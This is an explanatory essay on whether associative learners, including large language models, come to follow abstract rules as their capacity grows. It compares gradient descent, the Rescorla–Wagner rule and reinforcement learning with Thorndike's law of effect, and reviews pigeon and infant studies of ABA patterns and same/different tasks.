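# Whether associative learners come to follow abstract rules as their capacity grows

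## The claim that larger associative learners come to follow rules

An associative learner learns from experience through many small changes to the links between events, inputs or responses, with no rules written in beforehand. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a system can come to follow an abstract rule. Large language models have reopened the question, because they learn by adjusting links and yet do many things that look like following rules. The pattern "ga ti ga, wo fe ?" is about the smallest case in which the disagreement arises. Someone hears "ga ti ga", "li na li" and a few similar strings, then hears "wo fe" and has to supply the last syllable.

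A listener could choose the syllable that follows "wo fe" by recalling which syllables have usually come last. In the sixteen strings that Marcus (1999) and three colleagues made up for a study of seven-month-old infants, "ga", "li", "ni" and "ta" each come last four times. The listener would say one of those four but have no reason to prefer any of them, since "wo" and "fe" are both new. A listener could instead notice that the third syllable always repeats the first, and say "wo". Psychologists write this rule as ABA, where A and B stand for any two syllables. A listener who had heard strings like "ga ti ti" and "li na na" would have met the rule ABB instead, and should say "fe".

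It matters that the test syllables are new, because a learner can learn a lot by counting how often one word follows another. In the sentences "The boy loves apples. The boy loves oranges", "boy" follows "the" every time and "apples" follows "loves" half the time. But for "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" every such count is zero, so the counts cannot favour one string over the other. Surface matching, which is responding by similarity to particular training items or by their frequency, therefore cannot distinguish the two strings. An abstract rule is a relation that holds whatever items fill its places. Marcus and colleagues compare it to the equation y = x + 2, which works for any value of x.

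### Associations and neural networks

An association is a learned link that makes one event, input or response more or less likely to call up another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares the simplest kind to a footpath, which gets firmer each time somebody walks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, a person who associates salt with pepper goes straight from one thought to the other, with no stored instruction in between. A contingency, by contrast, is a fact about the learner's surroundings, namely that an outcome depends on a response made in a given situation. If a cat can get out of a box only by pressing a lever, its escape is contingent on the press. The idea that learned links explain most of thought and behaviour runs from David Hume's account of how ideas call one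 another up, through Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in boxes and B. F. Skinner's work on reward, to neural networks. Marvin Minsky built an early neural network in 1951 in consultation with Skinner.

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by links of different strengths. Each strength is an adjustable number called a parameter, and a large language model has billions of them. Before training, the network can do nothing useful (Rothschild 2026, *The New Associationism*), so what it can do afterward depends on how training sets its parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next. Gradient descent then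 changes every parameter slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. Suppose the text is "ga ti ga" and the network gave the last "ga" a probability of one in ten. After the change, it will give "ga" a slightly higher probability the next time "ga ti" comes up. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

Capacity is how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it by training networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculating how many bits each network retained. Capacity is the level at which this total stops rising as the amount of data increases. For networks built like OpenAI's GPT models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model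 of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about one bit of capacity for every 500 tokens. The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, so parameter count is only a rough measure of capacity.

A network can use its capacity to memorise or to generalise. Memorisation means storing training examples one by one, with no gain on new examples. Generalisation means performing correctly on examples that were not in the training data. A correct answer does not always show which has happened. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power 100 may have stored that line of text or done the multiplication.

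Generalisation is also a weaker achievement than following a rule, as the infant strings show. If "ni gi ni" is left out of the training set, the other three strings that begin with "ni" still end with "ni". A learner that has only linked an opening "ni" with a closing "ni" will therefore complete "ni gi" correctly, even though it has never met that string. The same learner cannot complete "wo fe", because it has learned no link for an opening "wo".

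### Bugallo's argument in five steps

Mehdi Bugallo argues that greater size moves a learner from matching surface features to following the rule. In a short article in the journal *AI & Society* and a longer essay on radical behaviourism and AI, both from 2026, Bugallo also argues that psychology was wrong to abandon behaviourism for cognitivism. Cognitivism explains behaviour by computations over mental representations, whereas behaviourism explains it by the learner's history and present circumstances. Skinner's "radical" behaviourism counts thoughts as behaviour too. They happen inside the body, but consequences shape them just as they shape a lever press. On this view, a language model's output is overt behaviour, the activity of its inner layers is covert behaviour, and the prompt is a set of cues that call up responses. Training leaves the model with a large number of small associations,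 and a new prompt sets off a new combination of them.

The part about rules takes up one paragraph of the essay. Pulled apart, it has five steps:

1. Gradient descent implements the law of effect.
2. A small model can capture only local regularities, so it predicts by surface matching.
3. As capacity grows, the mass of associations becomes large enough to capture abstract relations.
4. Following the rule lowers error more efficiently than surface matching does, so training selects it.
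5. This explains the abilities that appear in language models as they grow.

Bugallo bases these steps on general principles of conditioning. The essay cites experiments on reward and learning in the brain, but it reports no experiment of its own and cites none that compares small and large networks on anything like the ABA strings. Its account of rules does not depend on its conclusions about the study of networks' internals or about self-preservation in AI systems. Bugallo calls the end state "rule-governed responding", which can mislead because Skinner used "rule-governed behaviour" to mean behaviour under the control of a verbal statement of a contingency, such as a warning sign. A network that completes "wo fe" with "wo" has been given no such statement.

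The law of effect is Thorndike's principle that responses followed by good outcomes become more likely and those followed by bad outcomes less likely. To find it in gradient descent, one has to treat the text so far as the situation, the prediction as the response and the error as the outcome. Much of this is a choice of description, since nobody disputes what the training program does to the parameters. But one can check whether the change in the network depends on a response the network made and on the outcome of that response. Thorndike's cat learns only whether its own action opened the door. Reinforcement learning is similar, in that a system's own outputs receive scores and the better-scored ones become more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reward as a signal that evaluates an action without prescribing the correct one. Next-token prediction, however, does supply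 the correct token. If the mathematics of training shows that the parameters would change in the same way whichever token the network had picked, that counts against the law of effect as an account of pretraining. This objection would not apply to reinforcement learning, and *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) traces the core concept of reinforcement learning directly to Skinner's behaviourist school.

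The claim about small models is empirical, since a small network that reliably completed new strings by the rule would count against it. But Bugallo describes capacity as the number of neurons and connections without giving a size at which networks should start to do better than surface matching. Without a size, or at least a way of working one out beforehand, a defender can always reply that the network was large enough.

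The third step combines an empirical claim with a way of talking. The empirical claim is that greater capacity is what enables networks to learn abstract relations. An experimenter can test this by comparing networks that differ only in size, or by holding size fixed and changing something else. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) held size fixed. They gave networks a version of the infants' task, with arbitrary tokens for syllables and the last item left for the network to fill in. In their experiments on training data, they kept the design of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and varied the data. In one arrangement, some tokens appeared only in the A place during training and others only in the B place, and the test then reversed them. A network that had learned the rule should still complete the reversed strings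 correctly, but one that had merely linked tokens with places should not. If networks of the same size pass after one kind of training and fail after another, capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

Insisting that a large network has still acquired only associations is a way of talking about what it has learned. For Bugallo, rules are "the contingencies of the environment at an abstract level" and nothing more. This is close to the traditional view that associative learning mirrors the contingencies in the world and adds no structure of its own. Whether any finding could count against this description depends on how broadly the word "association" is used. In the usual sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an associative step depends on which particular contents experience has linked, while a step that works the same way for any content is characteristic of inference.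 Finding that the network consists of weighted links does not settle the matter, since such a network can implement a classical computer program. Suppose a large network has a mechanism that copies the first item into the third place, whatever the item is. If that still counts as association, then Bugallo's associations and the algebraic rules of Marcus and colleagues are the same thing for this task, and no experiment can distinguish them.

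Some writers use "associative" more narrowly. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) ties the word to how a transition between thoughts can be changed. Only further conditioning, never reasons, can change an associative transition. A model that follows "sleep" with "furiously" will come to follow it with "peacefully" after enough training on other text. From evidence of this sort, the paper concludes that if language models make mental transitions at all, those transitions are probably associative. A model whose transitions changed because somebody gave it a good reason would be evidence against that conclusion. Rothschild applies the word only to the learning process, the gradual correction of errors, and grants that deep learning also depends on network designs that the classical associationists never imagined. This usage leaves open what the process produces, which could well be a rule.

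Bugallo's fourth step, that the rule lowers error more and training therefore selects it, is an empirical claim. A network that has stored every ending makes no errors on the sixteen training strings, and neither does a network that has the rule. The rule has an advantage only if new strings keep arriving or there are more strings than the network can store. Even then, gradient descent changes a single network in small steps rather than choosing between a surface matcher and a rule follower, so it can reach the rule only if small reductions in error lead there. Networks that settled into surface matching when the rule would have given lower error would be evidence against the step. So would networks that learned the rule long after their training error had reached zero, unless something other than that error still favoured it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats memorising and generalising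 as competing processes with different timescales. If speed decides which one prevails, the rule's lower error on new strings is not enough for training to select it.

The last step explains emergent abilities, which are abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, judged by a stated measure. This step depends on the second, third and fourth, and adds the empirical claim that these abilities appear because the network has switched from surface matching to a rule. Bugallo says that any capability can emerge in this way, which is hard to test as stated because it rules nothing out. A testable version would be that one particular ability, such as completing "wo fe" correctly, appears together with the rule in a series of models of increasing size. Evidence against the explanation would include the ability appearing before the rule, the jump in performance vanishing under a finer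 measure, or the jump following a change in training data that happened to come with the larger models.

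## The law of effect and how neural networks are trained

Bugallo begins by claiming that gradient descent implements the law of effect. Whether it does depends on how the law is worded, and *Thorndike's law of effect and its inconsistent description over the years* (Domjan, 2026) found that many statements of it deviate significantly from Thorndike's own. A loose enough version, such as "learners do more of what works", fits anything that improves with training, so it makes sense to start with Thorndike's original wording and the experiments behind it.

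### Thorndike's cats and Skinner's contingency

In the 1890s Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes about 20 inches long and 12 high, with food in sight outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as pulling a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. A cat new to a box squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at whatever it could reach until it happened to work the mechanism. Thorndike timed every escape. In a box with the loop hanging at the front, one cat took 160 seconds on its first trial and then 30, 90 and 60. By the end of 24 trials it escaped in 6 or 7 seconds. Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of success had gradually stamped in the movement that led to it, while the useless movements died away.

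The successful act did not have to make sense to the cat. Thorndike opened one box whenever the cat licked itself, and cats learned to lick themselves to get out, although over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head. But the cat did have to perform the act, and five of the eight cats that Thorndike tried in a box with a thumb latch failed to learn to open it. He also noticed that cats learned an act more easily if they often did it in their ordinary struggling.

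According to Thorndike's law of effect, set out in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become, other things being equal, more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur when it does. Responses accompanied or closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected, and more satisfaction or discomfort means a bigger change. Because timing matters, Thorndike expected that a cat would almost certainly never form the habit of turning a button if doing so opened the door only after 500 seconds.

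Thorndike thought that the satisfaction only strengthened the link between the situation and the response. As Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, he did not think that the satisfaction became part of the association, or that the cat came to expect food.

Critics have long called the law circular. If "satisfying" just means "whatever strengthens a response", satisfying outcomes strengthen responses by definition. Thorndike tried to solve this by calling a state satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach or keep it, which an experimenter can check separately from whether the response was strengthened. *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* argues that without some such definition, the law reduces to the truism that what follows a response somehow influences later responses. The law can become just as empty when applied to neural networks. If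 every reduction in error counts as satisfaction, anything trained by gradient descent obeys the law automatically, and Bugallo's first step has no content. For it to have content, the outcome must depend on something the network did.

Skinner built this dependence into the three-term contingency of situation, response and consequence. If pressing a lever gives a rat food only while a light is on, the rat comes to press mainly when the light is on. The light signals that pressing will produce food, but does not trigger the press as a puff of air triggers a blink. Skinner called such behaviour "emitted", as opposed to the "elicited" behaviour that Pavlov studied. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts that he even said observers can detect no correlated stimulus when an emitted response occurs. In a 1939 letter, Skinner told Thorndike that he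 had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

In Pavlov's arrangement the middle term is missing. A bell rings and food arrives, whatever the dog does.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

The strongest evidence for Bugallo's first step is that psychologists did find a learning rule in animals that is the same as gradient descent. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972, to describe Pavlovian conditioning. Each stimulus, such as a bell or a light, has an associative strength w. The animal's prediction V is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. The outcome λ (lambda) is, say, 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by

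Δw = η(λ − V)

where η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.2, a bell that always comes before food goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488. The steps get smaller because the food is less and less of a surprise. If the bell has reached 1 and the experimenter then adds a light, V already equals λ, so the light gains nothing even though food follows it every time.

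Getting from here to gradient descent takes two lines. Let s be 1 for a stimulus that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so that V is the sum of w × s over all stimuli. Take the squared error and find its slope with respect to one of the strengths:

E = ½(λ − V)²

∂E/∂w = −(λ − V)s

Gradient descent moves each w a small step against the slope by adding η(λ − V)s, which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Engineers already knew it as the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. According to the documentation of pyndl, a software package for modelling this kind of learning, the two rules match exactly if the Rescorla–Wagner model has a single learning rate. The original model allows separate rates for different stimuli and outcomes. In a 1988 passage that Rothschild quotes, Rescorla called the delta rule "virtually identical" to the Pavlovian theory.

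The Rescorla–Wagner rule differs from the law of effect because it has no term for a response. λ is the outcome that occurred, and V is what the animal predicted. The associative strengths change by the same amount whether or not the dog salivates. Rothschild describes classical conditioning as learning to predict and operant conditioning as learning to control, and this rule describes prediction.

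Whether a training method is Pavlovian depends on what determines the outcome as well as on the learning rule. *Structure Learning in a Sensorimotor Association Task* (Braun, Waldert and colleagues, 2010) used the same rule in a model that chose among nine actions. The model received a reward of 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other, and the rule updated its estimate of each action's worth. Because λ depended on what the learner had just done, the model fits the law of effect reasonably well.

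### One prediction trained in two ways

Suppose a small language model reads "wo fe" and gives three possible next tokens these probabilities: "fe" 0.5, "wo" 0.3 and "ga" 0.2. The correct next token is "wo". The model computes the probabilities by giving each token a score z, raising e to the power of each score, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training changes the parameters that produce the scores, but the comparison is easier to see if we assume that training changes the scores directly.

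Next-token training raises the logarithm of the correct token's probability, which is

log p(wo) = z(wo) − log(e^z(fe) + e^z(wo) + e^z(ga))

The slope of the log probability of "wo" with respect to the score of "wo" is 1 minus the probability of "wo", or 0.7. The slope with respect to either of the other scores is minus that token's probability. Gradient descent therefore changes the three scores in proportion to (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). These values are the actual outcome, written as (0, 1, 0), minus the predicted probabilities, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so each token has its own version of the λ − V term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

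The training program never made the model choose a token. If it had, the update would have been the same whether the model chose "fe", "wo" or "ga".

The simplest form of reward learning is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. Unlike in next-token training, the model chooses a token at random according to its probabilities and then receives a reward. Each score changes by the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen token's probability. Suppose the model gives "wo" a probability of 30%, and the reward is 1 for "wo" and 0 for any other token. In 30% of cases the model chooses "wo", and the scores change exactly as in next-token training. In the other 70% the reward is 0, so the scores stay the same.

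| | "fe" | "wo" | "ga" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Next-token training | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| REINFORCE, if the model chooses "wo" | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| REINFORCE, if it chooses another token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, on average | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |

The average REINFORCE update is the next-token training update multiplied by 0.3, the probability that the model gives the right answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of next-token training raises the probability of "wo" from 0.3 to about 0.324. The average REINFORCE step raises it to about 0.307.

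This holds for any prompt with right and wrong answers. If p is the probability of a right answer, reward learning follows the slope of p, while supervised learning follows the slope of log p, which is the slope of p divided by p. The gap is large when right answers are rare. If "wo" had a probability of 0.001, next-token training would push its score up by 0.999, while REINFORCE would push it up by about 0.001 on average. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) makes the same point about whole answers, noting that unlikely sequences receive very little training signal from rewards.

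*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) shows how to remove the factor of p. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method averages the update over only the successful attempts instead of all of them. As the number of attempts grows, this approaches the supervised update. But if every attempt fails, there is nothing to average and the model does not change. With a success rate of 0.001 and 16 attempts, the model succeeds at least once only about 1.6% of the time. The method can therefore correct for how rarely a right answer appears, but it cannot strengthen a response the model never makes, just as the cats that never worked the latch could not be rewarded for it.

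Most systems subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward, to make the updates less noisy. With a baseline of 0.3, choosing "fe" counts as −0.3 and changes the scores by (−0.15, +0.09, +0.06), so "wo" gains a little even though the model didn't choose it. The baseline's effects cancel on average, so the average change is still (−0.15, +0.21, −0.06). If every attempt at a problem fails, the average reward is 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Answers also share parameters, so rewarding "wo" after "wo fe" may well make "li" more likely after "li na". Thorndike allowed for something similar in his law of assimilation or analogy, under which a situation with no response of its own may call up the response that belongs to a similar one.

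### Which stages of training obey the law

Developers usually train a language model in four stages: pretraining on general text, midtraining on a smaller curated collection, supervised fine-tuning on example answers to instructions, and reinforcement learning on scores for the model's own answers. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first three stages all fit the model to given text with the same objective and differ only in their data. These three stages are forms of error correction. Reinforcement learning follows the law of effect, since the prompt is the situation, the model's answer is the response, and the change to the model depends on the answer's score.

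Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguishes error correction from learning from reward, and compares the source of a reward to a film critic, who can dislike a film without any idea how to improve it. People have long confused the two. Widrow and Hoff described the delta rule, which corrects errors, as "trial and error", and Barto thinks that real trial-and-error learning went out of fashion in AI partly because researchers believed they were already studying it.

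Some recent work seems to remove the distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues show that some kinds of reinforcement learning can use the same likelihood objective as pretraining. The model generates answers, the program keeps the correct ones and gives them suitable weights, and the model then trains on them as if they were text. In their system, all the stages use one algorithm with a changing mixture of data. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, likewise write that most reinforcement learning for language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model itself generates the outputs.

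Training follows the law of effect when it strengthens answers that the model itself produced and that turned out well. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both contain the slope of the log-probability of an answer, but in supervised fine-tuning the answer comes from a file of expert demonstrations, while in reinforcement learning it comes from the model and carries a reward. Song and colleagues' algorithm moves this difference from the update rule to the data, which still consist of answers the model produced that turned out well. Their framework also lets a different model generate the answers. The learner then strengthens what that other model got right, which is closer to learning from a demonstration than to Thorndike's law.

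*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a special case of learning from reward in which the actions come from a fixed dataset and every correct token has an advantage (how much better it is than average) of 1. The algebra is correct, but this "reward" goes to tokens that the model did not produce, and it never varies with anything the model does. Similarly, a cat that is fed after watching the experimenter pull the loop has not earned the food by its own responses.

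A behaviourist might instead appeal to Thorndike's other law, the law of exercise, under which repeating a response strengthens it whether or not anything good follows. Pretraining does make continuations that are frequent in the training text more likely, but the law concerns responses the learner itself makes, and Thorndike later lost faith in it. Hearst describes an experiment in which Thorndike had blindfolded people try to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without feedback. The lengths they drew most often at first did not become more common. When he told people the actual lengths, they improved.

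Reinforcement learning, too, often combines trial and error with prediction. Many systems have a part called a critic, which learns to predict future reward by correcting its prediction errors. These predictions let the system judge an action before the final result is known. The part that chooses actions learns from their consequences. Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system like this in 1983 and trained it to balance a pole.

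So Bugallo's first step is right about reinforcement learning and wrong about pretraining. Someone could still defend all the later steps, which are about capacity and lower error, while describing pretraining as Pavlovian error correction, but could no longer say that consequences shape everything a language model does the way they shape a lever press.

### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

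Skinner thought of operant conditioning as selection, much like natural selection but within one animal's lifetime. Behaviour varies, and its consequences determine which variants persist. Barto describes reinforcement learning in the same way, but calls supervised learning "instructional" because the labels specify what the system should do. A forum post called *Optimisation* makes a related distinction, between behaviour that results from selection and behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve something. In the discussion that followed, readers disagreed about where gradient descent belongs.

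Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, some of which die while others leave more descendants. The argument against calling gradient descent a form of selection is that it computes one change at a time to a single network, with no variants competing or being rejected.

Defenders reply that selection would produce the same change. Suppose someone copies the network, nudges every parameter by a tiny random amount, and keeps the copy only if its error is lower. For small enough nudges, the change in error is the sum over all parameters of each parameter's slope times its nudge. The copies that are kept all moved downhill to some extent. Their sideways movements cancel out on average, so their average step points straight down the slope, as a gradient descent step does. Critics answer that this works only under simplifying assumptions, and that the actual training run has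 no rejected copies. In their view, the two processes share only small local improvements and some randomness.

The mathematical claim looks correct for tiny steps, but it gives Bugallo's argument little support. The variants in the thought experiment are networks, whereas the law of effect requires a learner to vary its responses to a situation. Each mutated copy's error would still depend on the token in the text, whatever token the copy itself might have output. In reinforcement learning, there is an actual pool of responses to select from. A model may attempt the same problem sixteen times, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Gradient descent is just the method the program uses to carry out this selection among responses.

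Even in animals, researchers have not settled how far reward narrows the range of behaviour. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) separates two effects of reward: rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, and it becomes less variable. The field treats the first as an axiom. On the second, some studies find that reward reduces the number of variants, while others find that even dominant behaviours keep rising and falling in frequency.

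### Punishment and the squeezing effect

Under the 1911 law, satisfaction strengthens a link and discomfort weakens it. Thorndike dropped the claim about discomfort in the early 1930s. In a typical experiment, a chick chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of food and company, and the other two led to 30 seconds alone in a small space. Reward reliably strengthened a choice, but confinement seemed to do almost nothing. Thorndike found the same pattern when he told people "right" or "wrong". Hearst is reasonably skeptical of this comparison. Thirty seconds alone is a mild punishment, and Thorndike did not count trials on which a chick that had just been confined refused to enter any alley. Also, a person who hears "right" knows what to do next time, whereas "wrong" rules out only one option. Skinner at first agreed with Thorndike but later conceded that severe punishment can be quite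 effective.

Language-model training also has an equivalent of telling a learner "wrong". When reward methods subtract a baseline, a below-average answer gets a negative value, and training lowers its probability. Methods that learn from pairs of answers raise the probability of the better answer and lower that of the worse one. Ren (2025) studied the effects of these negative gradients in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* and named a "squeezing effect" that occurs when developers apply them badly.

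The formula for the scores shows why this happens. Lowering a token's log-probability reverses all the signs, so every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, and the most probable token gains most. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes the last one down with a learning rate of 1 (unrealistically large, to make the effect visible). The scores change by (+0.9, +0.09, −0.99), and the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token has lost about half its probability, although training only targeted the third. If the second token was the right answer, the update has made the model worse.

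This seems to be punishment in the sense of the 1911 law, because a response with a bad outcome becomes less likely. It also shares the weakness that Hearst found in "wrong", since the signal carries no information about what the model should do instead. But Thorndike came to think that if punishment helps at all, it does so by making behaviour more variable, so that a better response can occur and be rewarded. The squeezing effect does the opposite, concentrating the model on the responses it was already most likely to give.

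One reply is that the problem is how people use negative gradients. The squeeze is worst when training pushes down an answer the model would rarely give, which can easily happen when the answer pairs come from a fixed dataset. A model that learns from its own attempts rarely produces such answers, so it is rarely punished for them. Another reply is that the baseline doesn't change the average update. A reward of 0 counts as a punishment with a baseline of 0.3 and has no effect without one, but it would be odd to say that only the model with the baseline was punished when both learn the same thing on average.

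This reply solves only part of the problem. Ren also looked at GRPO, a widely used method that has a model answer each prompt several times and compares the answers. A wrong solution to a maths problem often contains many correct steps. Penalising all of it lowers the probability of those steps too, which can hold back correct solutions that share them. Ren's remedy, identifying the tokens that training should not penalise, raised average scores on maths benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models. The difficulty with GRPO looks more like one of identifying which steps were at fault than one specific to punishment, because rewarding a correct answer also strengthens any useless steps it contains. Thorndike's cats faced a similar problem in working out which of their movements had opened the door.

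### What backpropagation adds

The delta rule can only train links that run straight from inputs to outputs, because it requires a target for each unit at the receiving end. A deep network has layers of units in between, and these have no given targets. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backward through the links, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the final error would change if a given inner link changed slightly. Every parameter in the network then gets its own correction, and the inner units can come to respond to combinations of inputs. Classical associationists linked events that an observer could point to, such as a bell and food, but had no procedure for building useful intermediate events.

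A learner without inner units cannot tell ABA strings from the others. Suppose it has to give a higher total when the first and third syllables match, and each of them is either "ga" or "li". It has four links: "ga" first, "li" first, "ga" third and "li" third. The two matching strings together use each link once, and so do the two that do not match. The totals for each pair of strings therefore add up to the same amount, so a Rescorla–Wagner learner cannot give both matching strings higher totals, however long it trains. A network with one inner layer can have a unit for "ga" in both places and another for "li" in both places, and backpropagation can find them. But these units only cover the matching pairs it was trained on, and it has none for a new syllable such as "wo".

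A network that could represent a relation may still fail to learn it. Braun and colleagues asked 20 people to learn which of nine buttons went with each of nine lights. In some rounds the correct button was shifted one way from the light, and in a later round the other way. Most people learned the second shift much faster than the first, so they had learned something about shifts in general. A simple neural network trained on the correct answers showed no such benefit, and neither did a model that learned from reward. Only a model that also tracked which kinds of mapping were likely, such as shifts or mirror images, learned the second shift faster.

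## Telling a rule from an association in infants and animals

Psychologists often test animals with a task called matching-to-sample. A pigeon sees a picture, the sample, with another picture on each side of it, and gets grain for pecking the side picture that is the same as the sample. Suppose the only pictures are an apple and a duck, and the trained pigeon pecks correctly on nearly every trial. It may be following the rule "choose the one that matches", but Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe two other ways to get the same score. Two pictures make only four possible displays, so the pigeon could memorize which side to peck for each display as a whole. Or it could learn two links, one from an apple sample to pecking the apple and one from a duck sample to pecking the duck. Either way it would be right on every trained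 display, so more training on those displays would not reveal what it had learned.

New displays can help show whether an animal has learned a rule or an association. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe an experiment in which Wright used three pictures, which make 12 displays, and trained each pigeon on only six. A pigeon that has linked each sample to a choice should also get the other six right, because they use the same pictures. A pigeon that has memorised whole displays should fail on them. Only a pigeon that has learned the matching rule should succeed with pictures it has never seen. Pigeons that had to peck the sample once, or not at all, before choosing failed even on the untrained displays of familiar pictures, so they had memorised whole displays. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times did as well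 with new pictures as with old ones.

### What a learner that adds up strengths cannot do

In a same/different task, the learner sees two items and should respond to AA and BB but not to AB or BA. The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up the strengths of the items present. To be generous to it, let each item have one strength, f, when it comes first and another, g, when it comes second, and let there be a constant b that is always added. The scores are

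S(AA) = b + f(A) + g(A)

S(BB) = b + f(B) + g(B)

S(AB) = b + f(A) + g(B)

S(BA) = b + f(B) + g(A)

The first two scores contain the same terms as the last two, so

S(AA) + S(BB) = S(AB) + S(BA)

To solve the task, the learner needs a threshold t that is below both same pairs and above both different pairs. The same pairs would then sum to more than 2t and the different pairs to less than 2t, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. The learner with four links failed on the ABA strings because of the same cancellation.

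Adding items doesn't help an additive learner tell same pairs from different pairs. With n items, the average score of the same pairs is b plus the average f plus the average g, which is also the average over all n² pairs and therefore over the different pairs. With a million items, the learner has two million strengths to adjust and still cannot do the task, so whether extra links help depends on what they connect.

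The usual fix is to add units that each become active only when two particular items appear together, which psychologists call configural cues. If all the single-item strengths and b are 0, the units for AA and BB have a strength of 1, and those for AB and BA have a strength of 0, the learner gets every trained pair right. But it has no trained units for pairs of new items, so CC and CD both score 0 and the learner cannot distinguish them. It also needs a unit for every ordered pair, which means 64 units for 8 pictures and 65,536 for 256.

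### Conforming to a rule and following one

A learner conforms to a rule on a set of items if its responses to them agree with the rule. It follows the rule if the relation between the items determines its responses. The learner with a unit for each pair conforms to the same/different rule on the pairs it was trained on, but does not follow it.

Testing with new items is necessary to tell a rule from an association, but it is not always enough. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, cite work in which pigeons learned to sort pictures with people in them from pictures without, and then sorted new pictures correctly. New pictures of people look like old ones, so similarity can explain this. Pigeons can also see similarities that a human experimenter doesn't expect. Colombo and Scarf mention pigeons that learned to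 match with red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so yellow and blue were not really new to them.

An animal that sees many items at once can use another shortcut. In one series of experiments that Katz and colleagues review, pigeons learned to tell displays of 16 identical icons from displays of 16 different ones. When the experimenters mixed repeated and different icons, the pigeons' choices shifted gradually with the amount of variety in the display. When only two icons remained, the pigeons either performed at chance or responded "same". They seem to have learned about the display's overall variety, which is low with only two icons, even if they differ.

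Katz and colleagues therefore ask for two-item displays, test items that are unlike the training items and appear only once, and accuracy on new items as high as on old ones. The last requirement is strict because lower accuracy on new items can be explained in more than one way. Suppose an animal scores 90% on old items and 70% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The animal might follow the rule on half of the new items, with 90% accuracy, and guess on the rest, which averages to 70%. Or its above-chance accuracy on new items might come entirely from their similarity to old ones.

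Failure on a transfer test is also hard to interpret. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons tend to be wary of anything new. Their accuracy can therefore drop because the test stimuli are unfamiliar, and a pigeon that fails may have learned the rule but be too disturbed to use it.

### Seven-month-olds and the ABA strings

Marcus and colleagues played each of 16 infants about two minutes of synthesised speech that followed either the ABA or the ABB pattern, then tested them on new syllables. In each test, a light flashed on one side of the booth. When the infant turned toward it, a speaker behind the light repeated a string such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe" until the infant looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. Infants who have picked up a pattern should attend longer to strings that break it. The infants looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the string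 broke the pattern they had heard and 6.3 seconds when the string followed that pattern, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference.

The infants could have done this without the rule. In both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", the vocal cords vibrate at the start of the first and third syllables but not the second. An infant who had learned this sequence of sounds would find "wo fe fe" odd. In a second experiment, the researchers chose syllables so that the sound features distinguishing the test syllables from each other did not vary in training. Again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the strings that broke the pattern (7.35 seconds against 5.6). But the infants might still have noticed only whether a string had a doubled syllable, as ABB strings do and ABA strings don't. A third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both have a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar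 pattern. The researchers acknowledge that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could still have told these two patterns apart.

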